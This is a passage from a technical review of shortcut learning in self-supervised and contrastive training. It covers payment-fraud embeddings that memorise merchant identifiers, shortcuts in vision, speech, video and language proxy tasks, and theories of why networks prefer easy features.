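The Foundation Purchasing Model, from Skalski and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Featurespace, is the best evidence that pretraining on payments can transfer to a new market. Its pretraining data covered a year of payments by 61 million cardholders at 180 European banks. The three test banks, all in other countries, had 17 million, 3.5 million and 1.8 million cardholders.

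For each of the three banks, a fraud classifier was trained on the bank's own labels, with and without the pretrained embeddings. The test payments came from different cardholders and a later period than the training payments. Both versions of the classifier also received basic payment attributes and 14 hand-made features, such as the number of payments the customer had made to the same merchant in the past month. That feature works for new merchants too, because it depends only on whether the merchants match.

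Skalski and colleagues measured the share of fraud by value that the classifier caught when its threshold was set to give five false alarms for every true one. The embeddings raised this share by up to 140%. If the hand-made features alone caught 10%, for example, a 140% increase would bring the share to 24%.

Continuing the self-supervised training on each new bank's payments gave about the same results. This is mildly reassuring, because if the embeddings had depended heavily on knowledge about particular merchants, further training should have let the model learn the local ones and improved fraud detection.

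But the banks were new and the merchants may not have been, since customers in different countries can use the same airlines, hotel chains and online shops. Skalski and colleagues don't report how many merchants appeared in both sets of data, or a separate score for those that didn't. The classifiers were also trained on labelled fraud from each new bank, so they could learn how the embeddings related to fraud there. The result makes it unlikely that pretrained payment models generally fail in a new country, but it doesn't show how this model would treat an unfamiliar merchant on the first day.

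### Did the proxy task cause the memorising?

The relabelling results are evidence that payment models memorise identifiers, but not that a proxy task causes them to. All the models in the test were also trained on fraud labels, which can lead to memorising directly. If a merchant had many frauds in the training period, a model can lower its loss by raising the score of every payment to that merchant.

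Zhao and colleagues trained two of the five models in the public test, a GRU and a plain Transformer, on the fraud labels from the start, with no proxy task. The smallest loss on CCT was 53.4%, so both models lost at least that much. Supervised training alone is therefore enough to produce the failure. The other three models may have picked up some of their reliance on identifiers in pretraining, but the published ranges don't show whether they lost more than these two.

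CARTA separates the stages better, because its encoder never receives fraud labels and stays frozen after pretraining. Its PR-AUC of 0.508 shows that a self-supervised encoder can preserve merchant and location information useful to a fraud classifier. However, Chandrahas and colleagues did not test how much the score would fall if the merchants were relabelled. Relabelling the inputs to a frozen encoder and measuring both the proxy-task loss and the fraud score would connect the two findings.

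### Relabelled merchants and real new ones

A relabelled merchant has a new identifier but keeps its old customers, prices, location and fraud rate, and its regular customers still have a long history with it. A shop that opened last week has few past payments, and it may sell something unusual or exist only to commit fraud. These differences could make real new merchants harder for a model than relabelled ones.

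In other respects the test is harsher than normal use. It replaced all the identifiers in Ant International's test data at once, including those of cards and devices that customers had used for years. An established bank would see a few new merchants at a time, among many familiar ones. A company entering a new market would face conditions closer to the test's. The 43.8% fall is therefore better evidence of how strongly the model relied on known identifiers than a forecast of what a bank would lose.

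When a model is tested on later data, its average score can hide how well it handles new merchants. Yeh and colleagues tested Visa's TREASURE on the last month of their data, and it picked the right next merchant 14.2% of the time. That figure covers both established merchants and any that had just appeared. Visa Research's *TransactionGPT* (2025) also tests on later data. In that paper, replacing a separate vector for each merchant with hashed vectors improved performance on a downstream task by 1.9% and made the model 22.6% smaller. The team suspects that the smaller model overfits less.

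That result can be consistent with the harm from hashing at Ant International because the comparisons differ. Visa's team compared hashing merchants with storing each one individually, while Zhao and colleagues compared hashed identifiers with none. Hashing could be slightly better than storing merchants individually and still be worse than leaving identifiers out. Neither Visa result includes a separate score for new merchants, and Chandrahas and colleagues leave a test with entirely separate merchants to future work.

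The closest experiment in card data deals with merchants that report a false category to avoid scrutiny. *Constrained Non-Affine Alignment of Embeddings* (2019) describes a classifier that predicts a merchant's true category, out of 50, from its embedding and its pattern of transactions over time. The researchers trained the classifier on merchants in Los Angeles and tested it on merchants in San Francisco. The embeddings mainly captured where a merchant was, so the researchers had to align the two cities' embeddings before the classifier could use them. The San Francisco merchants were new to the classifier, but they already had embeddings learned from their own transactions, which a merchant on its first day would not have.

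Customs officials face a similar problem with importers, and researchers there have tested models on identities that were actually new. *GraphFC* (2023) reports separate results for shipments whose importer or product code was absent from the training data. On these unseen cases, GraphFC did better than DATE, an earlier model that learns a representation for each importer and product code. GraphFC instead builds a new importer's representation from its links to shipments in a graph.

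## Which other proxy tasks have been solved by shortcuts?

Researchers have found shortcuts in proxy tasks for images, speech, video and text. Some changed only the proxy task and measured the effect on the downstream task, an experiment that is missing for payments. The clearest result comes from speaker recognition, where taking matching clips from different recordings instead of the same one cut the error rate from 6.30% to 1.72%. In several other cases, researchers showed that a shortcut existed but not how much harm it did.

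### Where a patch belongs in a photo

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) gave a network two square patches from the same photo and had it predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. The task was meant to teach the network about objects and their parts, because placing a cat's ear relative to its face is easier if you recognise both.

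The team expected one shortcut, which was to use lines or textures that continue from one patch into the next to work out how the two fit together. To prevent this, they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

A second, unexpected shortcut came from chromatic aberration, which occurs because lenses focus different colours of light slightly differently. In some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the photo. The separation between green and the other colours therefore depends on where a patch was in the photo. A network that detects this separation can locate both patches and so infer their relative position.

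Doersch and colleagues noticed this when they searched for patches with similar embeddings. Some matches showed quite different things but came from the same place in their photos. To check, the team trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

One of their two fixes removes the difference between green and magenta (red plus blue) from every pixel. If $p$ is a pixel's red, green and blue values and $a = (-1, 2, -1)$, the new pixel is

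$$
p' = p - \frac{a \cdot p}{a \cdot a}\, a
$$

For example, a greenish pixel (100, 160, 100) becomes the grey (120, 120, 120), while (150, 100, 50) stays as it is because its green value is already the average of the other two. The other fix replaces two of the three colour channels with noise.

The first fix raised the coordinate network's error on its best images to 0.321, which removed a little over half of its advantage over guessing. The rest may be unrelated to the lens. For instance, sky is usually at the top of a photo, and choosing the best 10% of images makes any predictor look better.

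Pretraining raised the object detection score from 39.8 to 45.7 with one fix and 46.3 with the other (mean average precision, out of 100). The team didn't report a score for pretraining without either fix, so it's unknown how much the colour shortcut lowered the score. Later researchers still took precautions against it. Kim, Cho and Kweon (2019), in *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning with Space-Time Cubic Puzzles*, trained a network to put shuffled pieces of video in order. They copied one colour channel over the others and shifted the pieces at random in space and time.

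### Two crops of one photo

Doersch and colleagues had rejected an easier task, spotting a patch that came from a different photo, because colour and lighting would be enough to identify it. Contrastive learning on images has the same problem. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, in which an encoder has to match two random crops of one photo, with crops of other photos as negatives. The crops may show different parts of a dog, so matching them should teach the encoder what dogs look like. But the crops usually have similar colours too, so the encoder could match them by colour instead.

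Chen and colleagues plotted how often each pixel intensity occurred in different crops and found that these histograms were enough to tell photos apart. They conjectured that networks use this shortcut, so they randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the crops to prevent it.

Increasing the colour changes from one eighth to full strength raised the self-supervised network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same increase lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. This supports the conjecture, because the colour changes should have helped both networks if they worked only by making the training images more varied.

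Changing the colours isn't enough by itself. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports an accuracy of 18.8% with colour changes alone and 56.3% with random crops as well. Without separate crops, the two versions of a photo have the same layout, and matching them by layout is probably even easier than matching them by colour. Chen and colleagues found that with any single kind of change, the encoder could match the pairs almost perfectly and still learn poor embeddings.

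The team also had to remove a shortcut in their software. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the examples that one chip processes together. Both crops of a photo were on the same chip, so the network could use these statistics to help identify the match. The team calculated them across all the chips instead.

### Two clips of one recording

In speaker recognition, the usual contrastive task is to match two clips from the same recording. The clips share a voice, which the encoder should learn, but they also share a microphone, a room and background noise.

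In *Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition*, Huh, Heo and colleagues (2020) added random noise and simulated echoes to the clips. They also trained the encoder so that its output would not reveal which clips had received the same treatment. Together, these changes cut the equal error rate on celebrity interviews from 25.37% to 8.65%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts a speaker as often as it wrongly rejects one.

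Added noise only partly solves the problem. *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling* (2025) argues that artificial noise and echoes vary less than the real conditions in which one person is recorded. In *SSPS*, Lepage and Dehak (2025) trained a SimCLR encoder with added noise and echoes, taking both clips in each pair from the same recording, and its error rate was 6.30%. The error rate fell to 1.72% when they used speaker labels, but only to take the two clips from different recordings of the same person. A model trained directly to classify speakers reached 1.34%.

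The change also helped DINO, which trains one network to reproduce another's output without using negatives, but only from 3.07% to 2.36%. The harm from a shared recording therefore depends heavily on the training method. Some of the improvement may come from training on the same voice recorded on different days, rather than from losing the microphone as a cue. But *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) finds that embeddings reflect the speaker more strongly, relative to the recording, when the clips come from different recordings.

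Lepage and Dehak also found a way to do this without labels. After ordinary training, the encoder tends to group clips by recording, and groups from the same speaker tend to be close together. They sort the training clips into 25,000 clusters and pair each clip with one from a neighbouring cluster, which is likely to contain the same voice in a different room. This reduced the error rate with SimCLR to 2.57%, achieving about four fifths of the improvement that labels had brought.

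The payment task of matching two pieces of a customer's history has the same structure, because the pieces share merchants just as the clips share a microphone. But we can't infer the size of the effect in payments from its size in speech.

### Which way a video runs

A network that can tell whether a video is running forwards or backwards might have learned that water falls and that people usually walk forwards. Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, trained a network to do this using optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. The network was right 98% of the time on UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions.

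Part of this came from black borders, which surrounded the picture in about 46% of the videos. Video compression leaves faint variations in the borders, and these look different when the video runs backwards. When the team made the borders completely black, accuracy fell to 90%.

To see what else the network was using, the researchers took the 1,000 clips on which it was most confident and grouped them by their embeddings. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in, so the network could use the habits of the people filming. The researchers digitally stabilized the videos where possible, and accuracy on those fell from 88% to 75%.

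Video compression, a third possible shortcut, turned out not to matter. The common H.264 format stores many frames as changes from earlier ones, which could leave a trace of the video's original direction. Wei and colleagues collected videos that had never been compressed this way, then made copies compressed forwards and backwards. Accuracy stayed between 58.1% and 59.1% whichever version they used for training and testing.

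A network trained on Flickr videos with the borders and camera movement removed still correctly recognised as reversed 76% of a set of Hollywood clips that film-makers had played backwards, compared with 80% for people. Pretraining on UCF101 videos cleaned in the same way raised accuracy at recognising actions from 79.3% to 86.3%. The comparison doesn't include pretraining on the original videos, so it can't show how much the cleaning contributed.

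Researchers now use the same task to train models that combine video and language. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) adds forwards-or-backwards questions to their training. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the model is given a clip and its reversed copy, separated by two seconds of black, and has to pick the reversed one. Some of the clips come from UCF101, where Wei and colleagues found the borders and camera movements. These cues may be less useful to a model that receives ordinary frames instead of optical flow, but that would be worth checking.

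### Which sentence comes next

Google's language model BERT learned from two proxy tasks. One was predicting masked words. In the other, next-sentence prediction, the model received two passages and had to decide whether the second followed the first in the original text. This was supposed to teach it how sentences relate. But the mismatched passages came from different documents, so the model could usually identify them by the change of topic.

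Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, kept the two consecutive passages but swapped their order in half of the examples. The topic is the same in both cases, and the model has to decide which passage came first. They trained otherwise identical models on each task and tested them on both.

| Extra proxy task | Accuracy on next sentence | Accuracy on sentence order | Average downstream score |
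|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction scored 90.5% on that task but did no better than guessing on sentence order. The model trained on sentence order did fairly well on both. Lan and colleagues conclude that next-sentence prediction teaches only topic. The scores show only that it doesn't teach order, but topic is the most likely explanation for the 90.5%.

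Because of the shortcut, training on next-sentence prediction helped little. It raised the average downstream score by only 0.2 points, while sentence-order prediction raised it by 1.1. Its gain was larger on a reading comprehension test, where sentence-order prediction raised the score from 61.7 with no extra task to 64.0. Next-sentence prediction did better at judging the sentiment of single sentences, scoring 91.1 compared with 90.3 for sentence-order prediction.

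The replacement task may also have a shortcut. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) gives the example of a biography in which one sentence mentions a birth in 1927 and the next mentions a job from 1960 to 1971. A model can order them by the dates alone. This shortcut would at least work on new biographies, and putting dates in order is a useful skill.

### When the model can see part of the answer

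Most language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. During training, they see the correct text before each token, even if they would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed that seeing this text can reveal most of an answer.

Their task is to find a path through a network of numbered points. Several arms lead out from a central point, and the model has to follow the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose one arm runs 7 → 5 → 1 → 8 and another runs 7 → 3 → 9 → 4. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (8), and should answer 7, 5, 1, 8. The only hard step is choosing 5 over 3. The easiest way to choose correctly is to work backwards from 8, through 1 to 5.

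In training, though, the model sees the 5 before it has to predict the 1, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 5 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later points no longer trains it to work backwards. It has to learn the first step from that step alone, which is much harder. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as too little training signal reaching the decision that matters most.

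The researchers trained models on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly, then tested them on new networks of the same shape. With *d* arms, the models found the right path about one time in *d*, no better than picking an arm at random. To confirm the cause, the researchers gave each model a random first step. In nearly every setting, the models then followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

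An average over individual predictions would hide the problem. Suppose there are five arms with four points each, and a model guesses the first point and copies the rest. It gets 20% of first points and 100% of the others right, so its average accuracy is 80%, but only 20% of its complete paths are correct. An average over all payments can hide failures at new merchants in the same way.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two fixes. The first was to hide the correct answer during training, which forces the model to work out the whole path from the question. This produced accurate models on some of the easier networks, but in most cases the models couldn't fit the training data. The second was to reverse the answer, so that the model starts at the goal and works back, and it helped far more reliably. Only one link leads back at each step, so the model doesn't have to plan.

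The failure is unusual because the test networks have the same form as the training ones, but the model has to continue from its own first step instead of the correct one. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how the result led to a wider debate about the limits of next-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that training on written-out intermediate steps can make such problems learnable, and their task provides none before the first point, so the result doesn't show that language models can't plan. They also suggest that the cheat could lead to badly planned stories, but they didn't test this.

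### Texture and other local clues in images

A masked autoencoder hides most of a photo and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) argue that this teaches the encoder to rely on texture instead of shape. They pretrained a masked autoencoder on photos from 100 ImageNet classes, then tested its embeddings on ordinary photos and on copies restyled with the colours and textures of other pictures. Accuracy was 70.30% on the ordinary photos and 12.57% on the restyled ones.

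Accuracy on the restyled photos peaked at 13.23% after 1,000 passes through the data, then declined slightly over the next 600, while accuracy on ordinary photos rose by about a point. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder was giving up general features for shortcuts. The decline is small, however, and long training may simply reduce accuracy on restyled photos. When they pretrained an encoder on restyled photos, its accuracy on such photos also peaked early, at 27.61%, and fell to 26.21%.

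Restyled photos are hard to recognise even for an encoder trained on them, which scores only 27.61%. That score is therefore a fairer comparison for the 12.57% than the 70.30% is. The gap between 27.61% and 12.57% is still large enough to suggest that the ordinary encoder depends heavily on texture.

Training the model to reconstruct restyled photos doesn't solve this, because the model can learn to copy the new textures. Fu and colleagues' method, HyGDL, trains the encoder to give a photo and its restyled copy similar embeddings, and passes style information to the reconstruction stage separately. On a test of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, HyGDL averaged 58.13%, compared with 52.73% for a masked autoencoder with restyling added. It needs 40% more computing time than a standard masked autoencoder.

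Small details can also give away the answer when the task is to detect a change to an image. Jenni, Jin and Favaro (2020), in *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics*, note that a network can use one eye or the mouth to tell which way up a photo of a face is, without learning about the rest of the face. In their own task, one network repaints part of a photo and another has to recognise that the new part doesn't belong. The second network could do this by looking for traces of the repainting, so the team also passed patches of unaltered photos through the repainting network to give both kinds of image the same traces.

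### Three kinds of shortcut

These shortcuts fall into three groups according to where the feature comes from.

| Source of the feature | Examples | Does it work on new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Colour fringes from a lens, the sound of a room, black borders, camera movement | Usually, if people record the new data in a similar way |
| Construction of the task | Edges that continue between patches, matching colours in two crops, a change of topic, a visible part of the answer | Yes, as long as the task stays the same |
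| Identifiers | Merchant IDs, card numbers, device IDs | Only for values in the training data |

The groups overlap. A microphone affects the sound of every recording, but a model can use this to solve the matching task only because researchers take both clips from the same recording. The metal token in the hospital X-rays that Geirhos and colleagues describe is a trace of the recording that also works as an identifier. Texture doesn't fit well in any of the groups because it is a real property of the object in the photo.

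Merchant codes are identifiers, so a model that relies on them can fail differently from one that relies on colour fringes. A new photo from the same type of camera has the same fringes, so a network can keep solving the patch task while its embeddings remain poor, and the problem appears only in the downstream task. A model that relies on merchant codes can also start to fail the proxy task itself when the merchants are new, unless hashing hides the failure.

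Identifiers are also harder to disguise. Researchers could shift an image patch by a few pixels or alter its colours and still leave the object recognisable. A merchant ID can't be altered slightly in this way, because its digits are arbitrary. Engineers can hide or replace the ID, but they risk losing useful information, such as whether a customer has paid this merchant before.

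## Why does training favour the shortcut?

Training changes a network less as its error shrinks, and a network can remove almost all of its error by using merchant codes before it has learned much about behaviour. In the batch of four cardholders, matching by merchant ID leaves a training signal about a thousand times weaker than matching by habits does. Several theories explain why networks learn the easy feature first and often never learn the harder one. Their proofs cover only linear or heavily simplified models, but experiments show similar effects in standard image networks.

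### The gradient in the four-cardholder batch

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. With InfoNCE, the gradient reaches the encoder through the similarity scores. If $p$ is the probability given to the true match, then

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{\text{true}}} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}
$$

The gradients on the scores of the wrong answers add up to the same amount as the gradient on the score of the correct answer, with the opposite sign. The training signal from each example is therefore proportional to $1-p$, the total probability that the model gives to the wrong answers.

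| What the encoder uses | Probability of the true match | Signal, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Spending habits | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Merchant IDs | 0.99986 | 0.00014 |

The order in which an encoder learns features affects whether it learns both. If it learns habits first, it still gets a signal of 0.13, which is enough to keep pushing it towards merchant IDs, but if it learns the IDs first, the signal is only 0.00014, so training barely pushes it to learn habits as well.

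Real batches also contain customers whom the IDs can't match, perhaps because they have moved house and changed shops. Suppose they make up 5% of the batch and the model can only guess for them. Each has a signal of 0.75, so together they contribute almost 300 times as much to the gradient as the other 95%. The encoder could still learn about habits from these customers, unless it memorises them individually.

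### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks can rely entirely on the simplest useful feature. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes. One piece is enough when one class has low values of the feature and the other has high values, while four are needed when the classes alternate in five bands.

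In one experiment, the data had one single-cut feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training the networks, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the five-band features had no effect. When the researchers removed the single-cut feature from the training data, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the five-band features.

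The team found the same pattern in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photo, always 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

The networks used the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, it could predict the right answer only 95% of the time, while each of the harder features could predict it every time. The networks ignored the harder features and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search for better training settings.

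By this measure, a merchant ID is simpler than a spending habit, because one linear step can map the ID's learned vector to a category.

### Gradient starvation

The four-cardholder calculation is an example of gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the signal for learning another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a theory of classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. In their definition, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

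$$
\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0
$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is how strongly the trained network responds to feature $j$. In other words, strengthening one feature weakens the network's use of the other.

They demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane. At first the classes interlocked, and a small network used both coordinates to separate them. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap that an almost vertical line could pass through. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training didn't change this, nor did several standard ways of reducing overfitting or switching to Adam, an optimiser that rescales small gradients.

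In a larger test, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers made 25% of the labels wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label about 85% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data.

A penalty on large output values raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network had still learned to use colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary network on blank images with only a colour. But it was less confident about colour, and it had learned shape well enough for shape to outweigh colour. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test data, so 68.4% is probably an overestimate.

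### Large margins

A network can rely on an unreliable feature even when a perfect one is just as simple, which starvation and simplicity don't fully explain. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, attribute this to a preference for large margins. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, even after every answer is right. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent moves towards the solution that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights.

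Their main experiment used 1,000 training examples, each with 300 inputs. One input was the label itself. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were random noise.

To add 1 to an example's margin, the model needs a weight of 1 on the reliable input but only 0.1 on the shortcut. Gradient descent favours a small sum of squared weights, and the weight on the reliable input would add 1 to that sum, while the weight on the shortcut would add only 0.01. The shortcut is wrong for about 100 of the examples, but the model can use the noise to memorise those. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

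A payment model could similarly use merchant IDs for most customers and memorise odd details of the 5% whom the IDs can't match. It then wouldn't necessarily learn about habits from the strong signal those customers provide.

Puli and colleagues also tried losses that stop rewarding an example once its margin is large enough. In the linear task, one of these gave nearly perfect test accuracy. They then used these losses to train networks to tell land birds from water birds in photos where the background usually matched the bird. On the hardest combination of bird and background, accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss.

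The proof doesn't apply directly to InfoNCE with cosine similarity, because the gap between two similarities can't exceed 2, while an ordinary classifier's margins can grow without limit. But InfoNCE also favours a wide gap. Merchant IDs and habits are both enough to identify the right match in the four-cardholder batch, but the gap is 1 with IDs and 0.3 with habits.

### Predictive and available features

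*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that other accounts often mix. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. The researchers varied both in synthetic data and measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did. They counted only this excess because some reliance on a shortcut can be sensible if it carries extra information.

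When the shortcut and the intended feature were equally predictive, networks relied too much on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the intended feature, they relied too much on it even if it was right 85% of the time and the intended feature 90%. Deeper networks were more biased towards the more available feature.

The team derived a rule for this trade-off in a simplified mathematical model. Let $a$ be how much the data amplify a feature, and let $\mu$ be how far apart the feature places the classes, which increases with predictivity. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear building block, depends more on the feature with the larger $a\mu$, so greater availability can make up for lower predictivity.

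In images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less predictive. In photos of birds, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved the network's recognition of the bird.

A shortcut's availability is hard to separate completely from its correlation with the right answer. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that measured availability rises as this correlation gets stronger.

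### Where the theories disagree

| Account | What the proof covers | What the experiments include |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias, Shah and colleagues | A network with one hidden layer and two useful features | Synthetic features, digits joined to photos |
| Gradient starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues | A very wide network, approximated as linear in its weights, with two features | Coloured digits, photos of faces |
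| Large margins, Puli and colleagues | A linear model | Photos of birds and faces, online comments |
| Availability, Hermann and colleagues | A very wide two-layer network, with further approximations | Coloured shapes, photos of birds and faces |

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and can't explain a preference between two equally simple features. They also dispute the theory of gradient starvation, because their linear task breaks one of the theory's assumptions, yet the penalty proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues still works there. Puli and colleagues think the penalty works because it evens out the margins.

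Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but Puli and colleagues' linear model relied heavily on a shortcut. The difference probably comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlapped, so no linear model could fit every example, and the best weights were finite. A linear model can then compensate for a larger input with a smaller weight. In Puli and colleagues' data, the classes were separable, and the noise inputs let the model memorise the exceptions to the shortcut.

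Researchers also disagree about whether the bias is inevitable. Hermann and colleagues conclude from their theory that it is inevitable in nonlinear networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested images that joined digits to photos and found that changing the network's activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, could steer the network towards using either the digits or the photos. But with enough training, the network still came to rely mainly on the simpler features.

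Most of this evidence comes from artificial combinations of features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, so researchers have used data whose features they could define themselves.

All four theories predict that a model will use merchant IDs to fill in a hidden category. The ID is easy to look up and predicts the category better than behaviour does, so even an ideal statistical learner would use it. Payment results like these therefore can't show which theory is right.

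### When an easy feature suppresses a harder one

The four theories concern classifiers. They may apply fairly directly to masked prediction of a category, which is also a classification task, but separate evidence is needed for contrastive learning. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added easy-to-learn features to images and measured what SimCLR still learned about their other features.

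In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. With a temperature of 0.2, a classifier using SimCLR's embeddings recognised the 20-pixel digit 98.7% of the time when both digits were that size, but only 20.3% when the other was 80 pixels wide. An untrained network scored about 16.5%. A network trained on labels stayed at about 99%, so the smaller digit was still legible.

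The team also stamped handwritten digits onto ImageNet photos. As they increased the number of different digits in the training set, the embeddings became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photos. The same change hardly affected a network trained on labels.

In the experiments, the closest analogue to a merchant ID was a random number attached to each image as extra channels. Both versions of an image carried the same number, which the random changes to colour and cropping did not alter. The number was unrelated to the picture, but it helped the encoder match the two versions. A few bits were enough to damage the embeddings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the encoder stopped using the picture completely before the number reached 15 bits. Larger batches and other contrastive losses didn't prevent this.

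The extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. A random number can't help a model reconstruct a photo. Masked prediction can still learn shortcuts from payments data, because a merchant ID does help a model fill in other fields, such as the category.

*Whence the Voice?* (2026) describes a related problem in models that locate sounds in video. When two things make noise, the one that initially matches the sound better can suppress the gradient for the other.

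### The log N cap

InfoNCE also limits how much shared information a batch can reveal. *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021) states the bound that links the loss to mutual information. With $N$ candidates, including the true match,

$$
I(u; v) \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}
$$

The InfoNCE loss can't fall below zero, so the lower bound it gives on shared information can't exceed $\log N$, however much the two pieces share. For example, picking one of four candidates takes only two bits of information.

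In the four-cardholder batch, habits alone are enough to certify 1.80 of the two available bits, and merchant IDs are enough to certify 1.9998. Once the encoder has learned the IDs, habits could add at most 0.0002 bits. The cap rises slowly with batch size, reaching only 10 bits with 1,024 candidates. An ID drawn from a million equally common merchants carries about 20 bits, so a batch would need about a million candidates to use all of that information. Chen, Luo and Li point out that a feature with 30 bits would need more than a billion.

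Real IDs carry less information than this because some merchants are much more popular than others. Habits can therefore still help somewhat with the task, unless the encoder combines several merchants.

The loss can guarantee only a limited amount of information in an embedding, though the embedding can contain more. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that, for any given feature, an encoder that ignores it and an encoder that preserves it can both reach the minimum loss. So an encoder can learn habits, but it may also reach the minimum loss without learning them.

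*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bound on shared information may not hold if the negatives aren't independent random draws. If engineers deliberately fill a batch with similar customers, the formula no longer gives a reliable estimate.

### Which features the encoder keeps

If several encoders have the same loss, the loss alone can't determine which one training finds. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, suggest that gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. They analyse a linear encoder trained with a contrastive loss simpler than InfoNCE.

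When the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, the smallest-weight solution provably keeps those that vary most between examples. It drops a useful feature that varies less, even though another solution with the same loss would keep it. A larger embedding should help. In a test with one random bit attached to photos from CIFAR-100, widening the network, which also enlarged its embedding, raised accuracy from 23.5% to 57.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the wider network itself, but the comparison didn't include the same networks without the random bit, so this effect wasn't measured separately.

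A larger embedding doesn't help when almost every example has its own irrelevant feature and that feature is identical in both versions of the example. Xue and colleagues prove that if the useful feature also varies slightly between versions, the smallest-weight solution ignores the useful feature at any embedding size. In their experiment with 15 random bits, increasing the embedding size didn't solve the problem.

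This second case is closer to the payment task. A customer's combination of merchants may be nearly unique, and cutting the history into pieces leaves the merchant IDs unchanged, whereas habits vary from one piece to the next. A wider embedding alone is therefore unlikely to make a payment encoder learn the habits.

### More data and larger models

More data may not reliably weaken the effect. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports that a model trained to match sounds with written descriptions suppressed an attribute. Adding data that explicitly described that attribute didn't fix the problem, but changing the structure of the training set did.

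More data can even push a model towards some shortcuts, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression. A rule $r$ has a total cost of

$$
L(r) + n D(r)
$$

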